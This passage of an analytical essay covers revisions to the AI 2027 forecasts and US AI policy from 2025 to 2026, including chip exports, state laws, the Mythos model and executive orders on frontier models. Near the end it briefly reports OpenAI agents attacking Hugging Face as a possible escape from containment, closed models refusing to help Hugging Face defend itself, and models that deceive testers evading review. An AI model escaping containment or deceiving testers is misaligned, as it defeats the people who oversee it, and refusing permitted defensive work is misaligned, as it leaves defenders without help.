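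A forecaster's median can also move later without any new thinking, just because time passes. If 2027 ends without AGI, the forecaster with the invented odds has to drop the 25 points placed on 2027 and earlier. The new median is the date by which half of the remaining 75 points, or 37.5, have been used up. The points for 2028 and 2029 add up to 27, so the new median falls in 2030 or soon after, at least a year later than before. People who expect something soon will therefore usually seem to be retreating for as long as it doesn't happen.

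This explains little of Kokotajlo's revision in 2025. His median moved by about three and a half years that year, even though he had not thought AGI especially likely to arrive in 2025. He had changed his mind about how fast AI research would speed up.

### Shorter again in 2026

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The scenario predicted that models would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best had solved 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also described the atmosphere of 2025 well, including impressive but unreliable agents that few people used outside programming. It put the leading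 company three to nine months ahead, while the group now thought the real lead was two months at most.

The 65% depends on the averaging method. The group averaged its predictions within each topic and then across topics, which gave 58 to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but nearly half of them were about computing power, which the group thought would distort the result. The time horizon could also be scored in two ways. It had grown at 66% of the pace on the graph that titotal had exposed, and at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model that matched the story. The group was grading its own forecast and could have chosen the kinder method, but it emphasised the harsher one.

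One can turn a pace into a date by dividing the months in the story by the fraction achieved. The story's takeoff began about 21 months after publication, and

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months

which leads to the end of 2027. The story's takeoff finished a year after it started, and at the same pace it would finish in mid-2029. Because the group expected growth in computing power to slow, it pushed these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

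Then the models improved faster than the group had expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had also lowered their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to four for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. The new models METR had tested, including Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024. Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release.

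Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from about three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or roughly six months at the pace he now assumed. So perhaps a third of his 18-month revision came from his judgment about what the measurements meant, and most of the rest came from the measurements.

News of this change is easiest to find on small technology sites. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reported it accurately, as did *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, an article labelled as AI-generated. National newspapers had covered the January revision. Some of the difference may be because readers had already seen headlines about experts moving the end of humanity closer, while one about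 an expert delaying it was unusual.

In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90% of the scenario's and shortened its forecasts slightly. It had also found two new ways to forecast the Automated Coder, using AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at about two, expected the amount above one to double every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

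log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 ≈ 21 months

That gives the spring of 2028. If the true uplift was only 1.2, the top of the range METR had found in a study, the same calculation gives about 33 months, or the spring of 2029. The forecast is less sensitive to this disputed number than one might expect. It depends more on the five-month doubling, which is based partly on surveys asking Anthropic's staff to estimate their own speed-up. METR's trial had shown that programmers can badly misjudge this.

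Kokotajlo was struck that the three ways of forecasting gave almost the same date, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than he suggested, because the same people chose the settings for all three and fed them into the same model. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. A new team member trusted the model less, and put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, where the model gave 70%.

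The group also announced that its dates would from then on describe how soon the technology could arrive if only technical limits held it back. Previously, some of the authors had allowed for government action and others hadn't, so the August dates are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The change also means that if governments or companies slow AI down, the authors can miss their dates without having misjudged the technology, so critics will have a harder time holding them to a particular year.

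Some parts of the scenario had not come closer to matching events. China had not merged its AI companies into one national effort, which the scenario depicted happening by mid-2026. The authors said their biggest error was about how much the public would worry about AI, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen.

### Honest revision and a misleading title

Forecasters should change their numbers when the evidence changes, and this group documented its changes unusually well. It published its medians, reasoning, code and errors, and paid a critic for finding some of the errors. By late 2026 it had moved its dates both earlier and later, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it would always find a reason to predict that doom was near, or that it was being forced into a steady retreat.

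Someone who expects to revise a forecast in a particular direction should revise it now, because the expected change is already part of what they believe. On 30 December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected to shorten his forecast when he revisited it within a few months, but he left his median unchanged. A week later the Guardian reported a delay, and in April he shortened the forecast by a year and a half. Much of that change came from public results he could not have known in December, but by this standard his published median was already slightly later than it should have been when the newspapers reported it.

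His record also shows long runs in one direction. Every change from 2018 to 2022 moved his AGI date earlier, every change in 2025 moved it later, and both changes in 2026 moved it earlier again. Such runs can happen by chance, especially since one new model can cause several revisions. They may also mean that he adjusts too slowly, which would be a forecasting fault but not dishonesty.

The title of AI 2027 is harder to defend, because the authors knew when they published it that 2027 was earlier than the date by which Kokotajlo, the lead author, thought AGI more likely than not. Lifland told AXRP that the story's timing had roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication the median had moved later, but shifting the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so they left it. Besides the hedge in the footnote, Astral Codex Ten gave its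 launch post the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

Putting a year in the title of *AI 2027* had benefits. Kokotajlo liked the echo of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 post of his whose predictions had held up well, and one defender argued that no other title would have attracted as much attention. Lifland thought many readers had rightly moved towards the view that AGI could come quickly, but conceded that the name had led people to fixate on dates more than the authors had expected.

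The year in the title of "AI 2027" was largely responsible for both the attention the scenario received and the loss of trust. If the title had said "probably around 2030", few people would have read it, and no newspaper would have reported a delay in its forecast. Krishnan's complaint about the title was fair, because busy officials will take a title as a claim, and the authors should have foreseen that. But his complaint was not evidence that AGI was far off. Throughout their revisions, the authors' median forecasts had put AGI within about ten years.

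In July 2026 the group published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, which proposes slowing AI research so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040, Axios reported. Kokotajlo discussed it on a podcast the following month and said that current trends put superintelligence only a few years away. Rodriguez and Cox had to explain in their summary of the interview that *AI 2040* was not a prediction.

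## What the plateau claim changed in Washington

Krishnan's objection to the title of *AI 2027* mattered because he was also helping to write American AI policy. But that policy was already about six months old when he and Sacks declared the warnings wrong, and Vice President Vance had defended it by saying that AI was taking off.

### The policy before GPT-5

President Biden's executive order on AI had told companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Three days later he signed an order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which according to Platformer effectively ended the testing requirements. Krishnan wrongly said on the legal podcast Law, disrupted that the Biden administration had "purely focused on existential risks". Biden's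 order also included measures on competition, privacy, discrimination and lost jobs, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA.

Vance set out the new line at a summit in Paris in February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, adding that too much regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In a passage reprinted by From the New World, he promised an action plan that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". Vance dismissed safety rules because he expected a great deal from AI, nearly the opposite of the reason Krishnan gave that September.

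The policy of selling American AI abroad also began early. Krishnan, who was in Paris too, spent the day after the speech with ambassadors who were angry that the United States would not sell their countries "something that a teenager in America can get access to". That May the administration agreed to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. In June it renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

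On 23 July, two weeks before GPT-5's release, Trump presented the AI Action Plan and signed an order to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips upwards. The order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), stated that its aim was for other countries to adopt American technology, standards and "governance models". It described AI as a foundational technology that would shape economic growth and national security "for decades to come".

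### Talk in Washington

After the launch, the idea that AI had stalled spread quickly among people who work in government. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, wrote that "tons of people who barely use AI" had asked him that week what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure, though he did not think it was one. He suggested that such people might be easy to persuade because they have little experience with some models. For example, someone whose employer bans one company's model for regulatory reasons might use only another at home, the one they happened to start with.

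Zvi quoted Kasten's post as a sign that Washington was "rapidly deciding" that AI would not improve much. The post is decent evidence of what people were talking about, but it describes one person's acquaintances, and Kasten named no official who had changed a decision. Daniel Eth, whom Zvi also quoted, thought the mood might not last. He suggested that if a rival released something better than GPT-5, people might stop saying that AI had hit a wall and start saying that OpenAI had lost its lead.

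Heikkilä and colleagues made a stronger claim in the Financial Times, writing that suspicions of a slowdown were "already starting to feed into US trade and tech policy". They cited Sacks's post and wrote that "soon after", Trump struck a deal with Nvidia to restart sales of its H20 chips to China. Unnamed analysts told them that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to making American chips and models dominant.

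Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, the only analyst they named on this point, was more careful. He said the administration wanted to help other countries adopt American AI, and that this departure from earlier policy was probably due to "a different belief in the likelihood of a hard AI take-off scenario". He did not say that GPT-5 had caused this belief. Officials who had never expected a takeoff would have acted the same way in July, and Ball's account of his White House colleagues suggests that most of them had never expected one.

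### The H20 dates

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after Washington barred it from selling its best chips there. In mid-April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 as well, and the company wrote off $5.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to resume H20 sales in China*. Nvidia announced the reversal on its website on 14 July, saying the government had assured it "that licenses will be granted" (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg's *Nvidia, AMD to Resume AI Chip Sales to China in US Reversal* (2025) called this a dramatic change from the administration's earlier stance.

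| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-April | The administration stops H20 sales to China |
| 14 July | Nvidia announces that it will get licences |
| 23 July | Trump signs the order on exporting American AI |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 8 August | The Commerce Department starts issuing H20 licences |
| 9 August | Sacks posts that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" |
| Mid-August | Trump says he might allow sales of a downgraded Blackwell chip |

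The date of the first licences comes from Digital Pakistan, a minor outlet, but the order of events does not depend on it. The government gave its assurance 24 days before GPT-5 was released, so the Financial Times had the sequence wrong, at least for the decision that mattered.

Two things did follow more closely on the launch. Trump agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, and he said he might allow sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's more powerful line, if the chips were "enhanced in a negative way". Neither looks like the result of a new assessment of AI. Transformer reported that the White House's technology policy staff had apparently not vetted the revenue proposal, and that some officials were thinking of resigning over it. If the staff who followed AI had no say in the deal, their opinion of GPT-5 can hardly have shaped it.

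Members of both parties in Congress objected too. Don Bacon, a Republican, called it "not a good deal", and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, called it a "dangerous misuse of export controls".

Zvi wrote at the time that disappointment with GPT-5 was not the reason the administration had made the Emirates deal, and that Sacks had been describing the AI race as a contest for market share long before August. "Causation doesn't run backwards in time," he wrote. In his view, GPT-5 changed nothing and was the latest talking point of people already determined to take this course.

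Yet in the same post he warned that a false impression of stalled progress might lead the government to make very poor decisions. The two statements are consistent if the danger lay in future decisions. A bad argument can help keep a policy in place even if the policy was adopted for other reasons. That influence is hard to detect because it keeps things from happening, such as meetings or questions that might have challenged the policy.

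People could support the administration's plan without believing that AI had plateaued. Dean Ball, the Action Plan's lead writer, had said that people who saw a slowdown in GPT-5 were "fooling themselves". In an interview with Wiblin on 24 September 2025, a few weeks after leaving the White House, Ball took the possibility of superintelligence seriously. He favoured measures that would be worth having whatever happened, since many steps that reduce catastrophic risks also make products more reliable and help with present harms.

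### State laws

The plateau claim did not stop California from enacting SB 53, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener to make the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it at the end of September, less than two months after the launch of GPT-5, which had supposedly discredited the case for such laws. The industry had lobbied hard in August. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, urged Newsom to oppose five AI bills, including Wiener's. OpenAI wrote to him suggesting that the state treat the company as complying because it had signed the European Union's code of practice, among other agreements. That suggestion was about duplicated rules and did not depend on how fast AI was improving.

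The White House had wanted to override state AI laws since before GPT-5. In his July speech on the Action Plan, Trump called for a federal framework that would do so. In an exit interview quoted by Transformer, Ball said he thought Congress would have to offer something substantial in return. He said companies could not expect protection from state law and lawsuits just for publishing some documents about their models, and that no American would think that fair.

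In November, Sacks set out his theory that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned the public against AI. He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and traced more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors. They included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the donors were connected with effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Some of its members prioritise preventing human extinction.

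The money is real, and readers of a report on AI risk are entitled to know who paid for it, but the funding explains public opinion much less well. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. If a campaign about godlike AI had caused public distrust of AI, more people would probably be afraid of godlike AI. Adelstein also pointed out that a warning is no less likely to be true because some rich people believe it. Sacks no longer needed GPT-5 for his argument, because an accusation about donors doesn't depend on whether the models are improving.

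The following month Trump signed an executive order directing the federal government to challenge state AI laws. The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* describes Krishnan as instrumental in writing the order. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to him, reports in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that he said the order would protect companies from "onerous state laws" and help the United States dominate the AI race.

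Krishnan gave his reasons at more length on *Law, disrupted* in July 2026. He said large states such as California and New York could in effect set rules for the whole country, and start-ups would have to hire lawyers to launch a model in 50 places. As a warning, he cited SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom had vetoed, and repeated its opponents' claim that it would have made open models illegal in practice. He wanted Congress to pass one national law covering what he called the four Cs: creators, communities near data centers, children and censorship. Until then, he said, the order gave the administration the tools to stop a state with a very onerous law.

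Slowing progress was not among these reasons, and it would have weakened them. If the models had stopped improving, a lead over China would matter less and a few months' delay for paperwork would do little harm. Krishnan had called imminent AGI a harmful distraction in September 2025, but he spent the next year defending a policy that makes most sense if something like AGI is coming soon.

### Mythos

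Eight months after GPT-5, Anthropic built Mythos, a model that the White House could not treat as ordinary. Krishnan recalled that the company told the administration about it a week or two before the public announcement. Officials saw that a model able to find weaknesses in almost any software would help America repair its own systems, but that a foreign government or a teenager in Eastern Europe could also use it to attack them. Krishnan said Vance trusted Microsoft and Apple to protect themselves and kept asking who would protect a water treatment plant in Indiana.

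Krishnan added, citing Sacks, that the government felt it had been "caught by surprise". This is the best evidence that complacency did harm. Officials could have used the months after they declared the alarming forecasts wrong to prepare for a model like this one. But it doesn't show that the plateau claim caused the surprise. The administration had been playing down such dangers since January 2025, and Krishnan says that the Action Plan did discuss the risks and that officials talked about them in private.

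Policy changed direction quickly. In early May 2026 The New York Times reported that officials were discussing a working group with technology executives and a formal government review of new models before release. That week Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. The center, formerly the AI Safety Institute, was now doing something close to safety work. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that the "doomer industrial complex" now included a growing number of federal agencies.

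That joke was an exaggeration, because the same government was also trying to drive Anthropic out. It had moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its models. Some officials were removing Claude from federal agencies over six months while others were trying to get Mythos into more of them. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

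### The order that Sacks delayed

Late in May the White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an order on advanced models, then cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against the order overnight. Sacks, who had left the czar's post by then, objected that the draft was "just something doomers wanted", according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

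He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of up to 90. So "doomers want it" was still a strong enough argument in Washington to stop a signing ceremony, but it delayed the policy by less than two weeks.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If the model will, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, then help choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary, and under one clause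 the order cannot be read as authorising any compulsory licence.

*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described the order as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. It was broader than the Biden order that Trump had revoked because the government would see the model itself, whereas Biden had asked for test results. It was narrower because it applied only if the developer agreed and only if the model was unusually good at hacking. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called its voluntary character a "continuing fiction" and expected officials to use the order to gain control over other things, including what models may say.

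Thierer's suspicion soon looked reasonable. In June the government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. It also forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of Mythos and paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Financial Times called this an "unprecedented intervention", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The restrictions were temporary, but they came from an administration that had earlier relaxed export controls so that American chips could be sold to Chinese companies.

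### "There will not be an FDA for AI"

By the end of June both Sacks and Krishnan had left their White House posts, though Sacks said Krishnan would remain an outside adviser. Nothing suggests that either man lost his job for being wrong about AI. Sacks's part in the May lobbying showed that he could influence policy without a White House post.

In parting remarks to the Financial Times on 3 July, Krishnan said "There will not be an FDA for AI", meaning a body like the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before they can be sold. He said an agency that required "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow everything down and was "never, never going to happen" under Trump. Some officials had publicly compared the planned review to the FDA before the May draft, so he was settling an argument inside the administration as well as reassuring the industry.

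Three weeks later the podcast's host, the lawyer John Quinn, asked Krishnan whether the administration had changed its mind about regulation. Krishnan disputed that, saying the government did not want bureaucracy but would still act if something threatened national infrastructure. This position is coherent, because an emergency check is different from a permanent licensing agency. But when Quinn asked whether the government could block a release, only weeks after it had held back two companies' models, Krishnan called the question "theoretical and moot" because the companies and the government worked together so well.

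By then he was describing AI in terms that the forecasters he had criticised might have used. He said "We are riding this exponent" and expected the models to get better faster, with consequences that countries were "only now starting to wake up to". He could believe this and still think AGI was far away, so he did not quite contradict his September 2025 remark, but he had stopped using the pace of AI as a reason for calm.

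He also called the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face perhaps one of the first cases of a model escaping containment, something "that people have long talked about". Those people were mostly safety advocates, but Krishnan took a different lesson from the attack. Hugging Face had tried to defend itself with the leading closed models, which refused to do anything that looked like hacking, so it had to rely on a Chinese open model. He concluded that America needed better open models. His point about the refusals is fair, though it doesn't address why the agents got out.

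### Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026

In September Jacob Coxon's warnings about self-improving AI brought the old argument to the president's attention. Trump dismissed the idea that AI could "kill us all" and said the country had to stay ahead of China (Hindustan Times' *Trump dismisses AI could 'kill us all’ warning* (2026)). The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, blamed effective altruism for the panic. Kanchwala (2026) took the headline *'Attempted Coup'* from his attack.

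Neither man needed the plateau claim to justify this, and the claim would have sounded strange a week after OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Trump's reason was China, as it had been when he pulled the May draft.

Three weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

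Between September and November, Trump went from denying the danger to calling it manageable. This was mostly a change of tone, and his condition about China stayed the same throughout. The shift was not steady either, since in his last remark he took back some of what he had offered in the one before.

Safety advocates had therefore made some progress on policy, but their reputation had improved little. For years many of them had asked for the government to see powerful models before the public did, and a Republican president who despised their arguments had arranged it. A demonstration that Mythos could break into computer systems persuaded his officials, who could see the danger without accepting any theory about machine goals or any forecast of AGI. "Doomer" remained an insult. In February 2026, two months before Mythos, Krishnan was still telling the European Union at a summit in India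 to be "less focused on doomerism".

The officials had also taken up only one of the advocates' worries. The June order applies to models that can hack, and Krishnan stressed that the government cared about "a very, very small set of models" with a few kinds of dangerous abilities. A model that deceived its testers or kept pursuing a goal its developers had not intended would escape review under the order if its hacking scores were low enough.
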